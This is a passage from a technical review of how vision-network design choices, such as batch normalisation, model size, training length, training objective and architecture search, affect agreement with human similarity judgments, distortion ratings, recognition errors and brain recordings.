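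The survey allows a closer comparison because it includes `resnet50`, `resnet50_gn` and `nf_resnet50`, whose names indicate batch normalisation, group normalisation and no normalisation, respectively. Sucholutsky and Griffiths don't discuss these models in the paper. If the training recipes are similar, the models' scores would show whether the VGG pattern extends to a network with shortcut connections.

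### Brightness-reversed images

One experiment suggests that batch normalisation makes networks more human-like. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao et al., 2018) tested networks on negatives, in which every pixel value x between 0 and 1 becomes 1 − x. This turns light areas dark but keeps the shapes, and people usually recognise such images easily.

The researchers trained a small VGG-like network with six convolutional layers, with and without batch normalisation, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10. In one test the network saw only ordinary images during training. In the other it also saw negatives of nine of the ten classes, and the researchers tested it on negatives of the tenth:

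| Images | Negatives in training | Accuracy without batch normalisation | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 12.2% | 28.3% |
| MNIST | Nine classes | 0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 21.4% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nine classes | 15.6% | 75.8% |

The differences are very large, and the figures are averages over five experiments. Dropout and weight penalties had no comparable effect. Batch normalisation made no difference in networks without convolutions, so it seems to help only with filters that can detect edges.

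Hosseini and colleagues interpret the result as shape bias, a preference for shape over colour. If that bias carried over to similarity judgments, batch normalisation should raise human alignment, the opposite of what the survey found. But recognising a negative only requires a network to ignore one kind of change, so the network could still group lizards with leaves because of their texture. The network in their study also had batch normalisation in every layer, including the fully connected ones, unlike the survey's VGGs.

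### Adversarial vulnerability

Other work links batch normalisation to a less human-like weakness, giving wrong answers after tiny changes to an image's pixels. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested the four VGG pairs in PyTorch's library, which are probably the same networks as in the survey. The table shows how often the correct ImageNet class was among a network's top five answers, first without and then with batch normalisation:

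| Network | Ordinary images | Random noise added | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 88.63% → 89.81% | 49.16% → 49.95% | 37.12% → 26.12% |
| VGG-13 | 89.25% → 90.37% | 52.55% → 52.12% | 29.16% → 20.63% |
| VGG-16 | 90.38% → 91.52% | 60.67% → 65.36% | 32.81% → 21.96% |
| VGG-19 | 90.88% → 91.84% | 64.86% → 68.79% | 34.19% → 24.49% |

Batch normalisation lowered every network's accuracy under attack by 8 to 11 points, while accuracy on ordinary images rose by about one point. Galloway and colleagues also trained their own small networks from several random starts, and batch normalisation made these less robust too.

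They suggest two explanations that bear on human alignment. The first is that forcing every feature to the same mean and variance discards information, so the network can't preserve the relative distances between its inputs. They illustrate this with a deep linear network in which two classes of points start out separate but are mixed together by the 14th layer. This is close to a claim about similarity, but the network is untrained and normalises with the current batch, so the example may be weak evidence about trained VGGs.

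The other explanation is that batch normalisation increases reliance on texture, which would help to explain lower human alignment. On CIFAR-10, normalised networks lost more accuracy when the researchers added noise, which spoils fine texture but leaves shapes and edges visible. The ImageNet results in the table don't show the same pattern. The normalised VGGs were at most negligibly more sensitive to noise than the unnormalised ones, and two were about four points more robust. The evidence for the texture explanation is therefore weakest for the networks that the survey tested.

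Benz and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to features that help with classification but that tiny changes can reverse. People don't notice such features, so a network that relies on them more could plausibly match people less well. They also trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different kinds of normalisation:

| Normalisation | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
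| None | 71.60% | 28.00% |
| Batch | 76.54% | 19.50% |
| Group | 74.69% | 20.34% |
| Layer | 71.08% | 17.38% |
| Instance (each map of each image separately) | 67.97% | 13.65% |

A mismatch between the inputs and the stored averages can't fully explain why batch normalisation reduces robustness. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) proposes that attacks succeed because they cause this mismatch, but layer and group normalisation have no stored averages and reduce robustness about as much.

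*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) later reported that adversarially trained networks without any normalisation achieve a better balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) adversarially trained only the batch-normalisation layers of networks on CIFAR-10. This made an already trained network moderately robust, but it didn't work for a network whose other weights were still random. The learned scales and shifts can evidently make existing features less fragile, so batch normalisation doesn't always reduce robustness.

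A network's vulnerability to adversarial attack is only indirect evidence about how closely its representations match human ones. Adversarially trained networks had more human-like invariances in Nanda and colleagues' tests, but adversarial training changes far more than the normalisation.

### Untrained networks

Researchers often compare a trained network with an untrained one to see how much of its match with people or brains comes from the architecture alone. Batch normalisation complicates this comparison because the two networks differ in normalisation as well as in their weights. Before training, the stored mean is 0, the stored variance is 1, γ is 1 and β is 0, so at test time the formula returns h almost unchanged. Leutenegger (2026) points this out in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, and adds that the layers of a trained network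 apply the averages gathered in training.

An untrained network's missing averages can be collected by passing images through it without changing its weights. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, did this with 50 batches of CIFAR-10 or THINGS images, at either the 32-pixel training resolution or the resolution of the later test. With averages collected at the test resolution, the untrained network kept its lead over the trained one in primary visual cortex, so missing averages didn't create the lead. The lead did depend on how the features were scaled.

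An untrained network's stored averages can have a large effect on its score. In one participant, collecting averages at 32 pixels changed the score by 0.047, more than the 0.028 gap between the untrained and trained networks. After Leutenegger standardised the features, the untrained network's scores with and without this step differed by only 0.002. A comparison with an untrained network is hard to interpret unless the researchers report both the state of its stored averages and how they scaled its features.

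### A controlled experiment

To settle whether batch normalisation lowers human alignment, researchers would need to train the same architecture with different normalisation and change nothing else. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 would be good choices because only ResNet-50 has shortcut connections. Each would need versions with batch normalisation, group normalisation and no normalisation, trained on the same images in the same order. All three versions should start from the same random weights, and the comparison should be repeated with at least five different sets of starting weights. If batch normalisation made no difference, the network without normalisation would be more human-aligned than the batch-normalised one in all five comparisons only once in 32 times by chance.

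The learning rate is the hardest thing to hold fixed when comparing networks with and without batch normalisation. Networks with batch normalisation can train at higher rates, so a rate that suits one version may be poor for another. Researchers could train every version at one shared rate and again at its own best rate. Some plain networks, which lack batch normalisation, may not train at all without special starting weights. With a standard initialisation, Galloway and colleagues couldn't train a plain VGG deeper than 13 layers on CIFAR-10.

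The comparison also needs to control for accuracy, which batch normalisation usually raises. The researchers could save each network at several points in training and compare versions that classify ImageNet equally well. They could then score these versions on the survey's six image sets and on THINGS, using the same layer each time. Repeating the scoring with centred features would show whether a difference comes only from the features' average values.

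If only the batch-normalised versions scored lower, dependence on the batch would be the likely cause. If group normalisation lowered alignment just as much, the cause would be something the two methods share, as seems true of adversarial vulnerability. A drop in VGG but not in ResNet-50 would mean the survey's finding doesn't apply to most modern convolutional networks. Benz and colleagues have already trained much of this set for their robustness tests, so scoring those networks against human judgments would be a quick first step if the weights are still available.

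## Image distortions, recognition errors and brain recordings

Most of the evidence on design choices so far comes from people's judgments of how similar objects are. Researchers also compare networks with people on how damaged a photograph looks, which pictures are hard to recognise, and how the brain responds to an image. Few design choices improve the match on all of these measures, as a choice that made networks more human-like in general should. Making a network larger, for example, improves the match on some measures and worsens it on others.

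### Judging small differences

BAPPS, a dataset built from 161,000 patches of photographs, contains many human judgments in which a person sees a patch and two distorted copies of it, for example one blurred and one speckled with noise, and picks the copy closer to the original. The patches are only 64 pixels on a side, so people attend to fine detail rather than to what the picture shows.

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, tested whether classifiers make the same choices. They measured a network's distance between two patches x and x′ as

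d(x, x′) = Σ_l [1/(H_l W_l)] Σ ‖y_l(x) − y_l(x′)‖²

where y_l is the normalised list of features at one position in layer l, the inner sum runs over all positions, and H_l and W_l are the height and width of that layer's feature maps. The copy at the smaller distance is the network's choice. If four out of five people picked the blurred copy, the network earns 0.8 for picking it too and 0.2 for picking the other one. The average of these values, times 100, is its Perceptual Score.

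Guessing gives a score of 50, an untrained network gets 64.3, and Kumar and colleagues put the human level at 73.9. Because this range is narrow, a difference of a point or two matters more than it would on ImageNet.

Among modern networks, better classifiers tended to have lower Perceptual Scores. With default settings, ResNet-18 had an ImageNet accuracy of 52.0% (on 64-pixel images) and a Perceptual Score of 68.5, while EfficientNet-B5 had an accuracy of 66.3% and a score of 67.2. The older AlexNet scored higher than both, at 68.9. A ResNet cut down to six layers scored 69.1, and removing more layers lowered the score. Perceptual Score therefore rises with accuracy up to a peak and then falls, with a correlation of −0.84 between the two past the peak.

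The study covers 722 networks, many of which differ from a standard one in a single setting. The table shows how much the score changed at the best value of each setting:

| Network | Default score | Shorter training | Changed weight decay | Central crops only | Narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
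| ResNet-200 | 67.6 | +1.9 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| ViT-B/8 | 67.6 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| ViT-L/4 | 67.9 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.4 |

Nearly every change that raised the Perceptual Score also reduced classification accuracy. ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 reached their best Perceptual Scores within the first few passes through ImageNet, when ResNets still misclassify at least three-quarters of the test images. Raising or lowering the weight decay from its default improved the Perceptual Score but reduced accuracy. Replacing random crops with central ones, which weakens the augmentation, raised the score for three of the five networks.

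Dropout and label smoothing were exceptions to the pattern. More dropout lowered both accuracy and Perceptual Score. More label smoothing lowered the scores of ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 but hardly affected those of ResNet-6 or the transformers. Label smoothing also lowered odd-one-out accuracy in the ResNet-50 comparison, so it is one of the few choices that seem to harm both measures.

### Why better classifiers might be worse judges

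Kumar and colleagues tested whether Perceptual Scores fall because good classifiers learn to ignore distortions, such as blur, that don't change what an image shows. On patches where all the raters agreed which of two distorted copies was worse, they measured how much further from the original a network placed the worse copy than the better one. In ResNet-200, this margin stayed fairly constant as training continued, even while the Perceptual Score fell. Networks with low scores also weren't generally less sensitive to distortion.

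Several other explanations also failed:

- Removing the shortcut connections from ResNets left the pattern unchanged.
- Training on fewer ImageNet classes narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200, but ResNet-6 stayed ahead.
- Comparing averages over the whole patch instead of position by position raised the scores and kept the inverted U.
- Fitting a linear layer to human choices shrank ResNet-6's lead from 1.5 points to 0.8 without removing it.

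The cause is still unknown, but the last result suggests that about half of the gap comes from how the larger network weights its features, and the rest from something a linear layer can't correct.

### Vision transformers and damaged photographs

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* uses another set of ratings, TID2013, which has 25 photographs with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. The researchers measured the distance between a transformer's outputs for the original and distorted versions, and correlated it with people's ratings of the distortion.

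Transformers agreed less with people when they were larger or were trained with stronger augmentation or more regularisation (here dropout and stochastic depth, which skips layers at random during training). Regularisation reduced agreement most in networks that had trained for a long time. These findings match the direction of Kumar and colleagues' results, except for weight decay, where a stronger setting could help.

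Showing a transformer the same images more often also lowered agreement, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. The length of training seems a more likely cause. In their comparison of image sets, described earlier, agreement was nearly the same for both sets at equal training length, even though the images in the smaller set recurred ten times as often.

These transformers come from the collection by Steiner and colleagues. Muttenthaler and colleagues scored some models from the same collection on THINGS, which allows a rare comparison of two human measures within one family of networks. Larger models agreed less with humans on distortions and usually had lower zero-shot accuracy on THINGS as well. Training on a larger image set helped on THINGS but not on distortions, although the gain on THINGS may partly come from longer training.

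### Agreement in recognition errors

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, measured whether networks fail on the same pictures as people. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because two observers can both recognise 80% of a set of pictures and fail on entirely different ones. In a darkened laboratory, 90 people completed 85,120 trials. In each trial, they saw an image for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern to interrupt further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories such as chair or dog. The 17 image sets included sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with blur, noise or low contrast.

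Simply counting how often a person and a network are both right or both wrong would be misleading, because two accurate observers agree most of the time by chance. Error consistency corrects for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. The share expected by chance depends on the accuracy of the human, p_h, and of the model, p_m:

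c_exp = p_h p_m + (1 − p_h)(1 − p_m)

If a model and a person each classify 80% of images correctly and their errors are unrelated, they should both be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, for an expected agreement of 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, their error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.25. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would produce.

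Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models, trained on between about one million and nearly one billion images. On sketches, most models made errors similar to each other's but different from people's, regardless of architecture or training objective. ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.74 with VGG-16 and 0.67 with a small vision transformer. Its error consistency was only 0.44 with another ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet repainted in the style of artworks. Changing the training images therefore altered the errors more than changing the architecture did, although the difference almost disappeared on silhouettes (0.71 with VGG-16 and 0.67 with the other ResNet-50).

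Architecture can still matter if it is restrictive enough. ResNet-50's error consistency with BagNet-9, which relies on small local features, was 0.31 on sketches. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks all find the same shortcuts in a given image set, while a heavily constrained network can't use them.

### What made errors more human-like

On five of the 17 test sets, people were more robust than the networks. These sets contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Models trained on more images made fewer errors on these five sets, and the errors they did make were more like people's. On the other 12 sets, where models had become more accurate than people, greater robustness did not make the models' errors more like people's.

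The number of training images can't fully explain how human-like a model's errors are. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images that another network had labeled, was very accurate on distorted images but had low error consistency with humans. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, had the most human-like errors among the models with large training sets.

To find out why, Geirhos and colleagues relabelled ImageNet with CLIP and trained two new ResNet-50s on the result. One learned from CLIP's top class for each image, and the other from its full set of probabilities, a form of distillation. The second network reproduced CLIP's probabilities almost exactly, yet neither network did much better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on any measure. In AligNet, by contrast, students took on much of their teacher's match with human similarity judgments. But those students were trained on similarities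 between images, while CLIP's labels gave only the probabilities of ImageNet's classes.

The advantage appeared only when a vision transformer was trained with CLIP's loss. A ResNet-50 trained the same way did poorly on distorted images.

Self-supervised networks differed little from supervised ones in how well they coped with distortions. Supervised networks matched SimCLR's strong results on noisy and low-contrast images when they were trained with the same augmentation. Augmentation could also explain some of the effect credited to the training objective in the odd-one-out results, because the SimCLR networks and the supervised ResNet-50s compared there were trained with different augmentation.

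Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand tiny, targeted image changes, had mixed effects on a ResNet-50. Stronger adversarial training made the model less accurate on randomly distorted images, and rotating images by 90 degrees halved its accuracy. The training also made the model rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do. Evidence that adversarial training produces human-like invariances therefore doesn't apply to every kind of image change.

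### Architecture and task in human brain data

Brain comparisons mostly measure how well a network's features predict the brain activity that an image evokes. Functional MRI (fMRI) records this activity in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue that each contain many neurons.

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, compared 72 networks with fMRI data from 16 visual regions. Even drastic changes in architecture, such as using no convolution, had very little effect on the fit. The training task had a clear effect, and networks trained on classification or self-supervised learning fit better than those trained on other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that the training objective mattered more than architecture when they compared models with human similarity judgments.

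Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks and the human brain*, also found that architecture made little difference among 14 convolutional networks, but in their study training made little difference either. They compared tables of similarities between object representations in the networks and in the brain. The networks fully captured how early visual areas represent real objects, but not how higher areas do. For artificial objects, they didn't fully capture the representations at either level. These results suggest that the networks share a limitation that the usual design choices don't remove.

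*Universal dimensions of visual representation* suggests why architecture might matter so little. It examines 19 ImageNet classifiers with different architectures and nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks. In both groups, most dimensions of a network's representation were specific to that network and had little in common with the brain. A small subset recurred across networks and also matched brain activity well. Changing the architecture may therefore mostly change the dimensions that don't resemble the brain.

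### A decline among the most accurate models

For years, networks that were better at ImageNet were also better models of the primate visual system. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this relationship has reversed. Models' agreement with Brain-Score's recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area, rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where models explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Agreement fell among more accurate models.

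Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of models from timm, the library used in the 491-model survey, on newer monkey recordings. EVA-02, a 2023 model that classifies ImageNet images better than people do, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

Their third test used an online game called ClickMe, in which players marked the parts of a picture they found most useful for recognising the object. The researchers then computed which pixels most affected each network's decision. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched the players best, capturing about half of the variation in their maps. More accurate networks relied increasingly on backgrounds, textures and even printed labels.

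Linsley and colleagues split the models at the turning point and tested whether architecture family, number of layers, number of weights, input size or training data explained the differences within each half. In the less accurate half, higher ImageNet accuracy and larger training sets were associated with better agreement with IT. In the more accurate half, none of the design choices explained the differences.

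That result is weaker than it may sound because the models were downloaded, so they differ in several design choices at once, as in the survey. The more accurate half also covers a narrower range of accuracy and contains many models with similarly heavy pre-training, which makes any single effect harder to detect.

The decline isn't inevitable either. Linsley and colleagues changed the training objective so that networks learned to classify images while relying on the same parts of the picture as ClickMe players, which standard ImageNet training doesn't require. Agreement with IT improved significantly.

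### Size, training length and image type in DINOv3

Scale appears more helpful when training is controlled. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* compares versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, trained from scratch. The researchers used fMRI from eight people and magnetoencephalography, which tracks brain activity over milliseconds, from four. For fMRI, they fitted a linear map from a network's features to each voxel's response and correlated its predictions with the actual responses to new images.

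Each increase in model size slightly improved the match with brain recordings. The average correlation rose from 0.096 for the smallest version, with 21 million weights, to 0.101, 0.105 and then 0.107 for the largest, with 1.1 billion. These averages are low because they include many voxels that respond weakly to images. The gain was greatest in higher-level regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, and smallest in the early visual areas.

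Training made a much bigger difference. In a separate analysis of the largest DINOv3, with seven billion weights, the average correlation rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. The model reached half of its final score after about 2% of training. It came to match early visual areas first, and needed far more images to match prefrontal regions.

To isolate the effect of image type, the researchers trained three copies of one network on ten million images each: everyday photographs, satellite pictures or microscope images of cells. Training on everyday photographs gave the best match to brain recordings in nearly every region, including the primary visual cortex, but the networks trained on the other two sets also matched better than an untrained network. All three factors matter for DINOv3. The study tested only one architecture and one training objective, so it can't show whether these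 factors matter as much in a convolutional or supervised network.

### The untrained network that seemed to win

If a network with random weights matched the brain as well as a trained one, the match would be due to its architecture. This at first seemed true of the primary visual cortex (V1) in Leutenegger's comparisons of small convolutional networks. With test photographs at 224 pixels, the untrained network had a correlation of 0.053 with V1, compared with 0.022 for the network trained by ordinary backpropagation.

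In a follow-up, Leutenegger found that the gap disappeared when the networks processed the photographs at 32 pixels, their training resolution. The follow-up also showed that a very simple measure can do well on this test. The average brightness of each photograph had a correlation of 0.054 with V1, as high as the untrained network's.

Later in the year, Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*, traced the untrained network's advantage to how the analysis treated the brain data. Voxels share a common pattern of response to almost any image. If the analysis leaves this pattern in, two photographs that both evoke strong responses count as similar, whatever they show. In V1, response strength depends largely on an image's contrast. The untrained network's similarities depended more on overall response strength than the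 trained network's did, which gave it an artificial lead.

In a second dataset, with eight people, the untrained network led the trained one by 0.116. Removing this component from both the brain data and the networks left the untrained network behind by 0.009. With that dataset's standard normalisation, the untrained network did not lead in any of 28 analyses. The trained network led in both datasets in an analysis planned in advance, which used a fitted linear map.

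Leutenegger has added notes to the two earlier papers saying that their V1 results aren't robust. But the trained network's small lead in the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects, remained when the network's features were standardised. Even in V1, fitted networks did worse than a simple description of each image's brightness and contrast, so this evidence doesn't support strong conclusions about architecture or training.

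### Why the results conflict

Distortion ratings and odd-one-out choices test different abilities. To do well on BAPPS, a network has to register how a blurred patch differs from a noisy patch of the same object. It could ignore such differences completely without scoring lower on THINGS. A larger or longer-trained network can therefore get worse on BAPPS while staying level on THINGS. Comparisons with V1 also mostly test low-level properties, as the brightness result shows.

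The measured match also depends on whether researchers fit the network's features to the data. Conwell and colleagues found that reweighting a network's features substantially improved its match with the brain, and in Leutenegger's data a fitted map reversed the ranking of two networks. Brain studies usually fit the features, but distortion studies usually leave them unchanged. Error consistency depends instead on the network's final choice of class.

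However, fitting can't explain why brain studies disagree about whether more accurate models match the brain better. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* fits features to human fMRI and finds that better ImageNet models match the brain better, while Linsley and colleagues fitted features to monkey neurons and found that the match declined as accuracy rose. The difference in species may explain the disagreement, but the recording methods also differ. An fMRI voxel averages over so many neurons that it may hide mismatches that electrodes pick up. The ClickMe results also count against a simple difference between species, since the most accurate models became less aligned with people as well.

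The range of models tested may matter most. Both Kumar and colleagues and Linsley and colleagues found that alignment rises and then falls as accuracy increases, but with peaks at very different accuracies. A study will therefore report that better classifiers are more human-like if most of its models lie below the peak, and less human-like if most lie above it. Gokce and Schrimpf's plateau in neural alignment could be an intermediate case. A controlled series such as DINOv3 avoids mixing model families but covers only part of any such curve.

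The table sets these results beside those for similarity judgments. A dash marks a combination that none of these studies tested directly.

| Design choice | Similarity judgments | Distortion ratings | Recognition errors | Brain recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture family | Little effect among convolutional networks; transformers trained on ImageNet-1k score lower | Inverted U in both ResNets and transformers | Little effect unless the design is very restrictive | Little effect in human fMRI |
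| Training objective | Large effect | – | CLIP's loss helps only with a transformer | Clear effect in human fMRI; training on ClickMe maps helps in monkeys |
| Distillation | Depends on the teacher | – | Little gain from CLIP's labels | – |
| More or different images | ImageNet-21k usually helps transformers | Little effect at equal training length | More images help on five of 17 image sets | Everyday photographs help in human fMRI; no clear effect among the most accurate models in monkeys |
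| Longer training | – | Harmful after an early peak | – | Helps DINOv3 |
| Greater depth or size | Disputed; mostly little effect | Harmful beyond very small networks | More training computation helps, with size and data combined | Helps DINOv3 slightly; plateau in monkeys |
| Augmentation and regularisation | Label smoothing is harmful | Mostly harmful; changing weight decay can help | – | – |
| Pruning | Possibly slightly harmful | – | – | – |
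| Batch normalisation | Possibly harmful in VGG | – | – | – |

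## Choosing an architecture by its human alignment

Sucholutsky and Griffiths concluded from their survey that researchers may be able to optimise directly for human alignment when they select or design an architecture. Existing architecture search programs can optimise any score a researcher gives them, including human alignment. Whether human alignment would be a good score depends on how much a search could raise it and whether a more aligned network would be more useful.

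### How architecture search works

A search starts with a set of allowed designs, such as all convolutional networks of up to 20 layers built from a fixed list of filter sizes. The program picks a candidate, trains it, scores it, and uses the scores collected so far to choose the next one.

The simplest searches choose architectures at random. An evolutionary search compares pairs of candidates from a pool and adds an altered copy of the higher-scoring one in each pair to the pool. A search based on reinforcement learning uses a separate controller network to choose one setting at a time, such as the filter size of the third layer. Training makes the controller more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores.

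Training the candidate networks takes most of the compute in an architecture search. Full training usually takes 300 to 900 passes through the data, so searches often train each candidate for only about 20 passes and use its accuracy at that point to estimate its final accuracy. Even so, some searches have used more than 20,000 GPU hours. Stopping earlier would save compute, but accuracy after one or two passes predicts final accuracy less well.

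### Similarity to a teacher as a guide

Bashivan, Tensen and DiCarlo (2018), in *Teacher Guided Architecture Search*, looked for a better early signal of how well a network will perform. They reasoned that a promising network starts to develop good internal features before it can classify well, and that researchers can recognise those features by comparing them with the features of a network that already performs well.

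They made the comparison with representational similarity analysis, using a table M for each layer of the candidate and for several layers of the teacher. Each entry in a table is 1 minus the correlation between the layer's activations for two images or classes. Each teacher layer t then gets the score of the candidate layer that matches it best,

S_t = max over candidate layers c of corr(M_t, M_c)

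and the average of these scores, TG, measures how similar the candidate is to the teacher. The search maximises

P + α TG

where P is the candidate's accuracy so far and α sets the weight of similarity. Suppose that α is 1 and one candidate has an accuracy of 0.22 and a similarity of 0.30, while another has 0.20 and 0.50. An accuracy-only search prefers the first candidate by a small margin, but the combined score prefers the other by 0.70 to 0.52.

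To check whether this score predicts final accuracy, Bashivan and colleagues fully trained 116 architectures, with a 54-layer ResNet as the teacher. After about two passes of training, the score predicted best with an α of about 1. Similarity to the teacher's early layers was most informative at first, and similarity to its later layers became more informative after about three passes. After that, a candidate's own accuracy was the best single predictor, so similarity is mainly useful when training is very short.

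They then ran full searches on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The table shows the lowest error found with a reinforcement learning search, averaged over three runs:

| Maximum depth | Training passes per candidate | Accuracy only | Accuracy plus similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers | 2 | 41.0% | 38.3% |
| 10 layers | 20 | 40.5% | 39.2% |
| 20 layers | 2 | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| 20 layers | 20 | 32.7% | 32.2% |

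With two passes per candidate, a search using the combined score found networks about as good as those an accuracy-only search found with 20. When both searches used 20 passes, the combined score's advantage in the larger search space was only half a point, less than the variation between runs.

In another experiment, the program searched for a small block of layers that researchers can stack into a full network. The search processed about 225 million training images, counting repeats, compared with about 1 billion for an earlier method called PNAS and more than 20 billion for the search that produced NASNet. The resulting network had a CIFAR-100 error of 17.42%, slightly below NASNet's 17.88%, but it did slightly worse than the PNAS and NASNet networks on ImageNet. Its CIFAR-100 accuracy was almost seven points higher than its teacher's, so a network that copies some of a teacher's similarities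 can still be more accurate than the teacher.

Bashivan and colleagues list several search methods that don't rely on similarity and needed between 0.11 and 4 GPU-days, compared with an estimated seven for their own similarity-based method. Many of these methods share weights between candidates, so they don't have to train each one from scratch. Bashivan and colleagues counter that weight sharing works only in search spaces where all candidates have the same number of weights.

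### Monkey recordings as the teacher

A developer who already has an excellent network has less reason to search for another. A brain is a more interesting teacher because it recognises objects well and researchers can record some of its activity but can't copy its design.

Bashivan and colleagues used existing recordings from 296 sites in the visual cortex of two macaques that had viewed 5,760 images of computer-generated objects on unrelated backgrounds. They made one dissimilarity table for V4, a mid-level visual area, and one each for the posterior and anterior parts of IT. They scored 1,000 candidate architectures after training each for a fifth of a pass through ImageNet, fully trained the ten with the best scores, and kept the most accurate.

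The chosen network had an ImageNet error of 32.54%, compared with 34.4% for the best network from an accuracy-only search. This gain of almost two points is promising, but the paper reports only one result for each kind of search, and in the CIFAR-100 experiments the best error often varied by a point or more between runs. In the CIFAR-100 searches, the monkey recordings were also a less effective teacher than the ResNet. The researchers suggest that more recordings and longer training of each candidate would help.

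Bashivan and colleagues used similarity to the monkeys' brains only to find the network, and they judged the finished network by its classification error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the search produced a more brain-like network.

### Human brain similarity in 95 networks

Blanchard, RichardWebster and colleagues (2018) tested a similar idea with human data in *A Neurobiological Evaluation Metric for Neural Network Model Search*. Their human-model similarity score is the Spearman correlation between two dissimilarity tables for the same 92 images, one from a network and one from fMRI recordings of IT, averaged over four people.

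They trained 95 versions of PredNet, a network that learns without labels by predicting the next frame of a video, on footage from a camera mounted on a car. They then gave each network a picture of an invented object and tested whether it could find the same object among 50 pictures after a change in lighting, colour or viewing angle. Guessing would succeed 2% of the time.

| Networks | Similarity to human IT | Matching accuracy | Next-frame error |
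|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most brain-like | 0.178 | 0.459 | 0.009 |
| All 95 | 0.106 | 0.367 | 0.092 |
| Ten least brain-like | −0.008 | 0.13 | 0.314 |

More brain-like networks did better on both tasks, but this may mostly reflect the difference between networks that trained properly and those that didn't. The ten least brain-like networks had about 35 times the prediction error of the ten most brain-like, which suggests that their training had failed. Detecting such failures doesn't require a brain comparison. Across the 95 networks, next-frame error was more strongly correlated with matching accuracy (rank correlation of −0.791) than brain similarity was (0.575).

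The brain score has the advantage of settling sooner. In networks that trained successfully, it became stable after an average of 33 passes, compared with 66.5 for matching accuracy, while the prediction error typically kept falling through all 150 passes. Blanchard and colleagues calculated that stopping each network once its brain score had settled would have reduced training time by 67% without worsening the final results.

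The study provides little evidence about architecture, because five of the six settings that varied concerned training: the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes, and the numbers of video sequences used for training and for validation. Only the filter size concerned architecture. The learning rate also correlated with every score. When the researchers controlled for it in the 95 networks, the links between brain similarity and performance were no longer statistically significant, though they were significant in a larger sample of 1,811.

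### Searching for similarity itself

Both studies used similarity to find capable networks. No one seems to have published a search that instead maximises agreement with people's similarity judgments. *Coupling Visual Semantics of Artificial Neural Networks and Human Brain Function* (2022) comes close by proposing similarity to the human brain as a criterion in architecture search, but it doesn't carry out such a search. The proposal is based on the finding that convolutional networks that classify images better also have more brain-like representations.

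This link between accuracy and similarity is a weak reason to search for similarity. If the two always rose together, a search for accuracy would already find the most brain-like networks. A separate search for similarity is worthwhile only when the most accurate networks are not the most brain-like, and it may then lead to a less accurate network.

Among strong classifiers, higher accuracy does not seem to predict better alignment. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.90 between ImageNet accuracy and Brain-Score for networks below 70% accuracy, and no significant correlation above it. PNASNet, whose architecture came from a search for accuracy, reached 82.9% on ImageNet but ranked only 13th on Brain-Score. The recurrent network CORnet-S ranked first. However, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment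 and Generalization in AI Models* finds that more accurate networks match human brain recordings better, both within an architecture family and, slightly less strongly, across 51 models pooled from four families.

Brain similarity may also fail to single out one architecture. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* compares networks trained directly to predict human brain activity. A network with a single chain of layers and another with separate branches both predicted the activity accurately, but they organised the information differently. In the single chain, lower layers contributed most to predicting areas towards the back of the brain, while in the branched network they contributed just as much to areas further forward. A search that scored only prediction accuracy could have selected either design.

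If a search scored partly trained networks against human similarity judgments, their early alignment might not predict their final alignment. Kumar and colleagues' ResNets agreed best with people's ratings of distorted patches within the first few passes through the training data, then got worse. Before running a search, researchers would need to repeat the test on the 116 architectures, this time checking how well human alignment after two passes predicts human alignment after full training.

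### How much a search could gain

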